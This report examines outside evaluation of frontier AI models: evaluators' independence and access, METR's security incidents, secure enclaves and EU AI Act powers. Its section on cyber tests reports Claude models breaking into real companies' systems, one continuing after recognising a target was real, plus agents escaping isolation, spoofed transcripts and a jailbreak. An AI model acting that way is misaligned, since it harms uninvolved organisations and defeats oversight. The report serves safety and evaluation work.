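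METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the main assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the same redaction right over this review, and METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

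METR handled confidential material differently in its earlier exercise with four companies. It first gave each company a private report with the full findings about that company. The companies then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR left the rest out of the public report.

### Publishing the evidence or only the verdict

Six weeks before the November assessment, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but wrote in a personal capacity. Cotra accepts that readers will generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but says they should not also have to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions.

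Cotra gives three reasons. Companies learn about one another's safety practices mainly from public documents, which rarely contain enough detail for others to copy them. Outside scientists, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from rapid progress, cannot help set standards without the facts. And when evaluators publish only a verdict, nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, so a company could choose the friendly one.

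The first reason can conflict with Anthropic's explanation for its redactions. Cotra wants competitors to be able to copy a company's safety work, while Anthropic does not want to help them build more capable models. These aims are compatible for something like a method for monitoring AI agents, but they conflict when the evidence of danger is the speed of the company's own research. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable, and notes that METR's report on the Hugging Face incident described its methods but left out its prompts and code.

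Cotra also doubts that outsiders can yet "verify" much, because companies' public claims about safety are too vague to prove or disprove. Apollo Research prefers to start from claims all the same. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that embedded evaluators try to verify or falsify them and report the result publicly. In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo will assess four claims:

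- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers.
- Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

A single well-documented attempt would disprove the third claim, but no practical number of clean transcripts could prove it. The first claim is vague, as Cotra's approach is, because the parties would have to agree on what counts as an incentive. Still, a written claim lets the evaluator hold the company to it. It also makes a redacted report easier to interpret, because "We could not confirm the third claim" is informative even when the evidence is missing. Cotra's approach works when nobody knows which claims are worth making, and Apollo's works better after that.

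Publishing a test that others can repeat also reduces the need to trust any one evaluator. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, thinks evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests are important alongside access. Hugging Face has an interest in the matter because it is in early discussions with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator.

### Talking to employees

Embedded evaluators can learn things from engineers that are not in any document. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz, bars Apollo from publishing information based on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

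Suppose an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can ask OpenAI for a formal attestation or look for the gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines and Apollo does not have the records to confirm the gap, it cannot publish the engineer's account. It can only tell readers that OpenAI declined to give an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions.

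The rule has some merit, because the engineer might be wrong or know only part of the story, and a formal statement is better evidence than an anonymous remark. Employees may also talk more freely if they know their casual comments will not appear in a report. But when the records cannot confirm inconvenient testimony, OpenAI decides whether evaluators can use it. The rule therefore does much less harm if evaluators can see most of the records, and under these agreements OpenAI also decides which records they see.

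Each member of Transluce's embedded team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Few companies would give unscreened people access to unreleased models, but a broad reading of "conflict of interest" could exclude a knowledgeable critic, such as a former employee who left after a dispute over safety. Outsiders could check for this if evaluators published how many people the developer had rejected and on which of the three grounds.

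Critics mainly complain that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September, after Anthropic had made the same commitment. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators, but says OpenAI appears to be retreating from Altman's pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

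OpenAI says the pilots are a first phase that fulfils a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz finds this plausible because the accord asks for less than Altman promised. Transluce expects a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, though it and OpenAI have not settled the details. Apollo's complaint in December that OpenAI had narrowed its access suggests that evaluators should get such promises in writing.

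### Money, equity and personal ties

An evaluator with strong publication rights may still be lenient with a developer. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Few organisations fully meet that standard, because evaluating an unreleased model requires the developer's cooperation.

Payment is the most visible of these ties. OpenAI pays testers directly or subsidises their use of its models. Transluce takes no payment for its pilot, and OpenAI covers only the computing, equipment and workspace. METR took no payment for its November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data. Free computing is less tempting than a fee because the evaluator cannot spend it on salaries, but the evaluator can still become dependent on it if it could not otherwise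 afford its research.

METR has other sources of funding, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. With that much money, it can afford to lose one company's goodwill, at least financially.

Equity creates a stronger interest, because a bad report could reduce the value of the evaluator's own shares. A possible takeover can create a similar interest. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but an evaluator's owners have a reason to stay on good terms with a developer that has been willing to pay billions for it.

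People also move between evaluators and developers. OpenAI has included cooling-off periods and conflict-of-interest disclosures in its rules for embedded assessments. A cooling-off period is a set time during which someone may not switch sides, or may not work on matters involving a former employer. It makes evaluators less likely to write with their next job in mind. In a field with few specialists, however, a long period can exclude some of the people who best understand the systems.

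Friendships between evaluators and AI company staff are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some staff from AI laboratories. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this disclosure and argues that it understates the problem. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw from evaluating Anthropic by that standard.

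### Whether METR can be a check on Anthropic

Gyges rejects a comparison by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, between embedded evaluators and the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Besides the personal ties, Gyges argues, METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company could not revoke. Anthropic invited METR in and could stop inviting it, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

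The staffing point has some force, because two and a half people working for eleven weeks provide about 27 weeks of work, or half a year for one person, on a question that Anthropic's own researchers could not resolve. The point about authority is stronger, because METR can publish a warning but cannot demand a document, order a fix or stop a release. Apollo Research similarly said that embedded evaluations in general may not achieve much if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

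METR said in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight or accountability. Gyges's criticism therefore applies more to Amodei's comparison than to METR's account of itself.

METR's reports in the autumn of 2026 also suggest that it is independent enough to criticise Anthropic. Within three weeks, it published findings that Anthropic's risk report was inadequate on misalignment, that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed a warning threshold and that the company had removed most of the best evidence. A friendly evaluator could have left all of this out. But three reports are not enough to tell what METR would do if a finding threatened a major product and Anthropic threatened to end the arrangement.

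An evaluator can feel that pressure without an explicit threat. By November 2026, METR had published at least eight reviews, evaluations and assessments of Anthropic's work in just over a year, including several that drew on internal information. An evaluator whose reputation depends on such access has a reason to keep it, even if it takes no money. Working with several developers helps, because losing one would not end the evaluator's work. A fixed-term contract that the developer could end only for a stated breach, such as a leak, would help more.

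Pooled funding would address the financial part of the problem. Developers would pay into a common fund in proportion to their size, and an independent board would choose and pay the evaluators. Developers could not then reward a lenient evaluator, stop paying a strict one, or shop around for the easiest test. The fund would also support evaluators who cannot raise tens of millions of dollars from donors. The board is the weak point, because companies that supply all the money will want some influence over who sits on it.

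Public funding replaces that influence with political risk, because a government can cut a budget or favour a national company. A public body can also receive legal powers that no private evaluator has. Neither kind of funding would by itself stop a developer from withdrawing access. To prevent that, the evaluator needs a contract the developer cannot easily end or a legal right of access.

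## Protecting models, data and test material during an evaluation

A contract lets a developer sue a tester who leaks a secret, but it doesn't keep thieves out of the tester's computers. Evaluations can also harm people and companies that signed no contract, such as patients whose records appear in the test cases or companies whose servers an AI agent reaches during testing.

| What needs protection | Who might expose or damage it | Possible harm |
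|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model, especially one without safeguards | Thieves, or a tester who shares or misuses the access | Attackers get a capable model that refuses nothing |
| Documents about training, release dates or incidents | Careless or dishonest staff at the evaluator | Competitors learn trade secrets |
| The expert's unpublished questions | The developer, by storing them or training on them | Later models score well from memory |
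| Personal data in test cases | Anyone who hosts the test | Patients or job applicants lose their privacy |
| Hazardous outputs | Testers, or anyone who gets into their saved transcripts | Dangerous instructions spread |
| Outside computer systems | The tested agent | Uninvolved companies suffer a break-in |

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of roughly half of 31 language models. Such leaks can be accidental, but *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knew the questions could also train a model to underperform on them, or to behave safely only on them.

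In April 2026, a small group of unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through an outside vendor's systems. Anthropic had restricted the model because of its hacking ability. According to VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber model through vendor environment*, the access began the day Anthropic announced the model.

### How METR protects an unreleased model

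METR holds secrets from several competing developers at once. In February 2026 it described the controls it applies when a developer gives it access to an unreleased model.

METR sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation. Documents and chat channels carry the level as a prefix, so staff don't have to remember it, and nobody can share a document externally without explicitly marking it. Information about an unreleased model, including its abilities, the testing dates and the developer's name, belongs at the most restricted end.

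METR then gives the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the developer the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers on that evaluation can send the model prompts or read its replies, and they work in a private copy of METR's testing software.

Limiting the number of people who know a secret reduces leaks even if everybody is honest. METR had about 30 staff in 2025. If each person who knew a secret had a 1% chance of accidentally revealing it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 26% with 30 people and 4% with four.

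METR staff need a credential that meets the FIDO2 standard, such as a hardware key, to log in. A fake login page can capture a password but can't reuse this kind of credential. Most services also accept only devices that METR has approved, and METR limits which programs can run on its computers. Software collects logs from most platforms, checks them for signs of stolen accounts or unauthorised access, and escalates any alert that staff have not resolved within 12 hours.

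Staff can also give secrets away. METR checks backgrounds and references before hiring, and trains new staff individually, with live practice in answering sensitive questions. Its policy lists easy mistakes, such as putting a secret in the name of a calendar event that then appears on a screen outside the meeting room. Even a truthful denial can leak information. If an employee says that METR has no access to three developers' models but declines to comment on a fourth's, the listener can guess that METR has access to the fourth's. METR encourages staff to report possible lapses in a dedicated channel, and it logs and reviews slips and near-misses.

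METR's *System and Organization Controls Report* contains an outside auditor's opinion that METR's controls were suitably designed as of 1 August 2025. A report of this type describes the controls on one date and does not test whether staff follow them over time. This one covered only METR's main evaluation platform, not developers' sandboxes or non-production accounts. The theft that METR suffered in March 2026 began outside that platform.

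### The theft of a key in March 2026

On 31 August, METR (2026) published an account of two security incidents. In the earlier one, a researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through a dashboard written largely by AI. A fault silently disabled the dashboard's Google login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and got an agent to reveal its API key, the code that lets software query a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free.

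METR gives several reasons why nobody noticed sooner. Its evaluations often use enormous amounts of text, and unreleased models produce so many spurious error messages that staff had grown used to them. The internal usage dashboard did not show every user when requests were hitting the developer's rate limits. The credits were free, so spending had no natural ceiling, and METR could not set a limit on this kind of key.

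The key worked only for models already on public sale, and the researcher had no access to sensitive models or documents. METR and its security consultants, Calif, found no sign that the attacker had taken anything else. METR's practice of limiting access to people who needed it worked well here, because the attacker could reach only what the researcher could.

METR cut off the researcher's access, replaced the exposed credentials, wiped the researcher's laptop and told the developer. It then tightened its rules on putting METR credentials or data on other people's infrastructure, required a security review before researchers make an application public, and added spending alerts to keys where possible.

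### The exposed database in May 2026

In early May somebody warned METR that hackers were targeting it. They appeared to want money and possibly access to frontier models. They probed METR's public systems, automating much of the work with AI agents, and tried to trick staff into giving up their credentials.

During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query a database through its public transcript viewer. The queries returned public data by default, but a bug could have given an outsider unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain results only from non-sensitive models, but somebody had mistakenly included some outputs from sensitive ones, a category that covers unreleased models and hidden chains of thought.

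METR took the query service and nearly all its other public services offline at the start of the attack. It restored the query service a few days later without noticing the bug, and learned of it only when an independent security researcher reported it. METR paid the researcher a bounty.

The attackers had tried the query service in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read any non-public data. To reach the sensitive transcripts, they would have had to find the bug, identify the right files and download them without triggering an error message, which METR considers highly unlikely. This is reasonable evidence, though it comes from METR, whose reputation was at stake. METR also believes that nobody reached its most sensitive information, such as details of model architectures and training.

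METR now keeps its public applications on separate infrastructure from its internal systems, so that a mistake in one should not expose the other. It has also hired a security lead, shut down unnecessary older systems, made its credentials expire sooner and increased logging. The incident showed that confidentiality levels protect a transcript only if somebody has stored it in the right place.

### When the tested agent reaches real systems

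METR's controls are mainly meant to keep out intruders and prevent leaks of confidential information. An evaluator who tests a model's ability to hack also has to stop the model from reaching systems outside the test.

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. All six used a test environment from Irregular, an outside evaluation company. The models were attempting capture-the-flag exercises, which involve breaking into a simulated network to find a hidden piece of information. They ran without the usual filters and monitoring against misuse but still had their safety training.

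The three models responded differently when they met signs that the systems were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a company whose web domain matched the name of the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in none did it stop for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on a public registry. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose infrastructure the model then entered. Its reasoning had noted early on that this would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then concluded that the environment was a simulation.
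- **An internal research model** broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on the day it began the review. Four days later, it notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions.

The immediate cause was a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular that left the test machines connected to the internet. A false statement in the prompt that the models had no internet access made this worse, because it gave them a reason to treat every real system as part of the exercise. Neither company had checked all the connections beforehand or watched the runs live.

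Reading a sample of transcripts afterwards would probably not have caught the problem. With only six such runs in 141,006, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including one.

At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. A month later, its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also attributed them to the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to take harmful actions to finish a narrow task. Closing an open connection is not enough if a model will continue despite signs that it has left the exercise, because the barrier then has to withstand an agent that is trying to get through. OpenAI's agents had used a previously unknown flaw to get out of an isolated environment.

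The incidents also show that AI developers can share a weakness when they rely on the same few suppliers. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, Irregular was the outside testing firm in incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

### Anthropic's new rules for outside testers

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. It has since resumed them, after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

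- Run the test in a hardened sandbox (an isolated computing environment) whose only outside connection is to the model's own interface. Check this before every evaluation.
- Before the main run, have the model look for ways out of the sandbox, under close human supervision and without internet access.
- Confirm that the task is solvable, because agents often look for another route when the intended target is offline.
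- Say in the prompt which systems and actions are in and out of scope, and phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if somebody has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic live, and end any run that leaves the agreed scope.

A sealed sandbox is unsuitable when a test requires internet access. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic says that, for tests of this kind on unreleased models, it will work with evaluators to establish whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. Until they can, the choice is between a less realistic test and one that puts people outside it at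 risk.

Live monitoring depends on records that the agent cannot alter. METR investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's offices, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Testers could check the transcripts against network logs kept outside the sandbox.

A sandbox can also reveal who is running the test. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that it had put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite the institute's precautions, the agent identified the institute and one of the operators, and worked out when the institute had done some of its research. An agent that can do this could also work out that it is being tested.

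### Who can see what

The technical arrangement for running a test determines which side has to trust the other.

| Arrangement | What the developer can see | What the expert can see | Main remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted interface | Every prompt and reply | Replies | The developer could keep the questions and train on them |
| Hosted interface with zero data retention | Prompts and replies while its servers process them | Replies | The expert cannot check that nothing was stored |
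| On-site room with company hardware | Potentially everything on its machines | Replies, plus documents and records that stay on the premises | The expert's notes and questions are on the developer's equipment |
| Secure enclave | Neither prompts nor replies | Replies or a score, but not the weights | A flaw in the chip or software could expose both sides' secrets |
| Cryptographic proof of which model answered | Every prompt and reply | Replies and the proof, but not the weights | The questions remain visible to the developer |

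Zero data retention is the easiest improvement on an ordinary interface. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, say that zero-retention arrangements and contracts have long kept outside testers' prompts confidential. Trask and colleagues warn, however, that questions could still leak into training by accident. A single misconfigured log would be enough to cause such a leak.

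Working on site suits investigations that depend on confidential records, because the developer can show the records without letting copies leave. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) called on-site evaluation the preferred format but considered it unfeasible at the time. In 2026 METR spent six days at OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, and several evaluators now have staff embedded with developers. These arrangements protect the developer's secrets much better than the expert's, so an expert with valuable unpublished questions may prefer to run them elsewhere.

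### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is hardware that encrypts a program's memory while the program runs, so that even the owner of the computer cannot read it. In an evaluation, the developer and the expert both send their secrets into the enclave, and only the agreed result comes out. Trask and colleagues describe a procedure that works roughly as follows:

1. One party rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. This gives that party no special power except the ability to switch it off.
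2. The chip calculates a hash (a digital fingerprint) of each layer of software as it loads, and signs the list with a key that derives from a secret built into the chip.
3. Each party checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with those of software it trusts. If anything differs, it sends nothing.
4. The developer sends in the encrypted model, and the expert sends in the encrypted questions.
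5. Both parties review and approve the code that will run.
6. The enclave runs the code, sends the result to whoever the parties have agreed should receive it, and shuts down. The chip destroys the key to its memory.

Reviewing the code is difficult because the code can itself be a trade secret. The developer may not want to show how it runs its model, and the expert may want to hide the scoring method. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. If none of those functions can send data out of the enclave, the hidden code can't do so either.

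Both sides still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could forge signatures or leak its keys, and whoever decides that the software is safe. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design in which a key server releases decryption keys only to machines verified to be running approved code. If the developer controls that server and approves the code, an outside expert must still trust the developer. Anthropic is exploring versions in which other parties would check the code and run their own key servers, but describes this work as early research, and not all AI chips fully support the technology.

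### From a five-row trial to a real model

In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tested the idea with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, as it was then called. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, an old and freely available model, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call, of which moving the files, computing and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds. The trial showed that two organisations could complete the procedure, but neither risked anything confidential.

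Tests with real confidential material followed in August 2026. AVERI, the AI auditing institute, tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions that the industry consortium MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the testers could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies.

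The AVERI test used only one rented machine with a single NVIDIA H100 chip. Flash Lite is a small model, and much larger ones would need clusters of enclaves, which Trask and colleagues have not yet tried. They put the computing overhead at less than 5%, citing an NVIDIA blog post. As in the 2024 trial, they found that legal agreements and code reviews were a bigger obstacle than computing.

The secrecy was also less complete than the procedure suggests. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect or restrict all the code that runs Gemini, because part of it is proprietary and rewriting that part with open components would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also could not rebuild the machine's operating system to check that it matched the published source. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what software was running. An enclave is supposed to make it unnecessary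 to trust the computer's owner, but here Google owned the model, the cloud and the verification service. The test still protected AVERI much better than an ordinary interface would have, but it did not prove that the questions stayed secret.

Costs are far higher without suitable chips. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a small Llama model in an enclave on ordinary processors.

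| | In the enclave | Same processor type, no enclave | Graphics chip, no enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |

Most of the extra cost came from running without a graphics chip, and the enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. At these speeds, a test with 3,220 answers of 1,024 tokens each, about the minimum for SecureBio's virology questions, would take three weeks in the enclave, compared with about four and a half hours on the graphics chip. The added time would be a bigger problem than the bill, which would rise from $4 to about $190.

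Memory limits also forced Schnabl and colleagues to compress the model. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test in the enclave, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed version on the graphics chip. An expert who tests a compressed model for dangerous knowledge could therefore underestimate how much the original has.

Developing these tools costs more than running them. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation — Secure Enclaves for LLM Evaluation* records a two-year grant of $10,943,400 from Open Philanthropy for OpenMined's work on evaluating frontier models in enclaves.

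The same methods can protect personal data. MedPerf, a platform from MLCommons, tests medical AI systems on patient records without the records leaving the institution that holds them. The US standards agency NIST has an agreement with OpenMined to use its software for evaluations that involve sensitive or real-world data. A hospital that wanted to test a chatbot on real messages from patients could use such a system to keep the messages from the developer. The hospital would still need to decide which of its own staff and testers could read the chatbot's replies, since these might repeat details from the messages.

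### Vetting testers and limiting hazardous outputs

Mutual secrecy makes it more important to choose testers carefully. In the Gemini test, the prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and only AVERI could decrypt the answers. A developer that can't see the prompts in an enclave wouldn't notice if a tester asked for something unrelated to the evaluation, so it has to decide beforehand whom to trust and which code to allow.

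Background checks are a common first step, and OpenAI also screens the members of Transluce's embedded team. But background checks detect dishonesty better than carelessness. There is no sign in METR's account that the researcher whose key was stolen meant harm, and a background check would probably not have prevented the theft. Giving people access only to the models their work requires protects against both dishonesty and carelessness.

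How closely testers are vetted should depend on which version of a model they will use. METR treats a publicly available model as sensitive if the developer has disabled its safeguards or a government has restricted access to it. A tester cleared to use the ordinary product should therefore need separate approval for the helpful-only version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests.

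Developers also have to consider their testers' suppliers. A developer may know every biologist on a panel but nothing about the company that hosts the panel's transcripts. Tlaie and Farrell recommend that national bodies, such as AI safety institutes, certify or accredit outside evaluators. Accreditation could spare evaluators a separate inspection by every developer and would make it harder for a developer to reject a critic on a pretext. It could also shut out small teams that can't handle the paperwork, unless the requirements depend on how dangerous the model is.

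Even trusted testers should produce and keep as little hazardous text as possible. SecureBio's virology test leaves out overtly hazardous material, so its transcripts are less useful to a thief than transcripts of weapons questions would be. METR has used short retention periods, separate silos and encryption for its most sensitive data. However, if testers delete transcripts early, nobody can re-examine a disputed result.

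An enclave could go further and release only a final score, so that nobody read the dangerous answers. But the expert could not then find scoring errors or tell a wrong answer from a refusal. As one compromise, the enclave could score every reply and release a small random sample to one or two vetted specialists. If the automatic scorer mis-scored 5% of the replies, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one mistake.

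## Legal routes to access: regulators, platforms and courts

These precautions matter only if the developer agrees to take part. Most outside testing of frontier models is still voluntary, so a developer can refuse without breaking any rule.

### When a developer declines

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a restricted model for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that UK AISI had not received the model for testing before release, the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the decision raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier AI.

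Anthropic explained in a blog post that only a set of US organisations had Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others at home and abroad (quoted in Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month, Politico reported a likely reason the UK institute had not received the model, which was that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models.

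On 12 October the British government said that early access would continue after all. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was very confident about testing the latest models but would not promise that the arrangement would last, saying, "You have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). The institute's access had depended on a foreign company and that company's government, neither of which had a legal duty to provide it.

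A tester with voluntary access may also be unable to complete its tests. In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards after six hours of expert red teaming. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red teamers had confirmed the fix, but the institute could not properly test the final configuration. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of the result, and that companies have no obligation to listen to evaluators. OpenAI did respond to this finding, so the more immediate problem was that the institute had no right to a second test.

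### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can evaluate a model to check whether its developer complies with the EU's AI Act. It can do this only if the documents and information it has already requested are insufficient. It can also evaluate the most advanced models to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue a warning.

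A request for access has to state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and the fines for refusing. Article 92 itself mentions only programming interfaces and other "appropriate technical means", including source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, is much more specific. The Commission can ask for:

- the model's weights and source code
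- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during use
- every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and potentially more

On paper, this access goes well beyond what OpenAI granted its embedded evaluators in 2026. But it must suit the aim of the evaluation, so the Commission would find it harder to justify demanding model weights when ordinary queries could answer its question.

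The rules also guard against access that is useless in practice. The Commission can set a minimum speed and capacity for the interface. At one query a minute, for example, the 30,000 trials needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would take about three weeks. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which gives evaluators much the same protection as zero data retention.

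### Who carries out the evaluation

The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement or directly from the Scientific Panel. A developer can object that an expert lacks the required competence or independence, but the Commission decides. Developers have more control under private agreements. Transluce, for instance, needs OpenAI's approval for every member of its embedded team.

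When the Commission assesses independence, it has to consider shared owners, staff or resources, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This could count against the organisations with the most experience, because they gained it by working with developers. The regulation does not automatically exclude them, so the Commission will have to weigh experience against independence in each case.

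Appointed experts must protect business secrets and maintain suitable security throughout their work. The Commission must assess their security arrangements before it appoints them, and can dismiss an expert who fails to keep information safe. EU law also binds experts to professional secrecy after their appointment ends.

These duties protect developers well but do little to inform the public. Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish the findings of an evaluation. METR's negotiated access to Anthropic led to public reports, though with redactions, whereas an expert working under Article 92 could see far more of a model and publish nothing.

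If the Commission moves towards a fine, the developer has a right to see the evidence against it, which may include other companies' secrets. The regulation therefore lets a small number of named outside lawyers and technical experts see the unredacted file. They cannot be employees of the developer or pass the contents on to it. The developer itself receives the documents cited against it with the confidential parts removed.

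### Whether the Commission has used these powers

The European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw a model from the market. It prefers to begin with technical discussions but may use its formal powers when these are not enough (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*).

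By October the EU's AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The office sent the requests after deciding that the documents both companies had supplied voluntarily were insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

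In early December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*), so it had not yet used Article 92 to demand access to either company's models in these cases. If it finds the replies inadequate, it will have one of the grounds for doing so. Formal investigations could open in December or January.

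The companies may argue that the Act does not apply. It exempts research, and the break-ins happened during testing. People familiar with the investigation told Bloomberg that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk, but some lawyers doubt it. The scope of the exemption matters to outside experts because, as Apollo Research argues, some of the most serious problems may arise before a model's release. Under a broad exemption, only voluntary agreements would cover that period.

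Staffing is another limit. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Outside experts could fill part of the gap, but the office would still need staff who can decide what to ask for and recognise an incomplete answer.

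### Researchers' access to platform data

Article 92 gives rights to a regulator, while Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act also lets independent researchers obtain data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. NTIA noted in 2024 that the Digital Services Act treats researchers' access as essential to holding platforms accountable.

The route to non-public data works as follows:

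1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator. The application describes the data, the research and the planned security measures.
2. The coordinator in the country where the platform is established vets the application. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose the project's funding and promise to publish the results free of charge.
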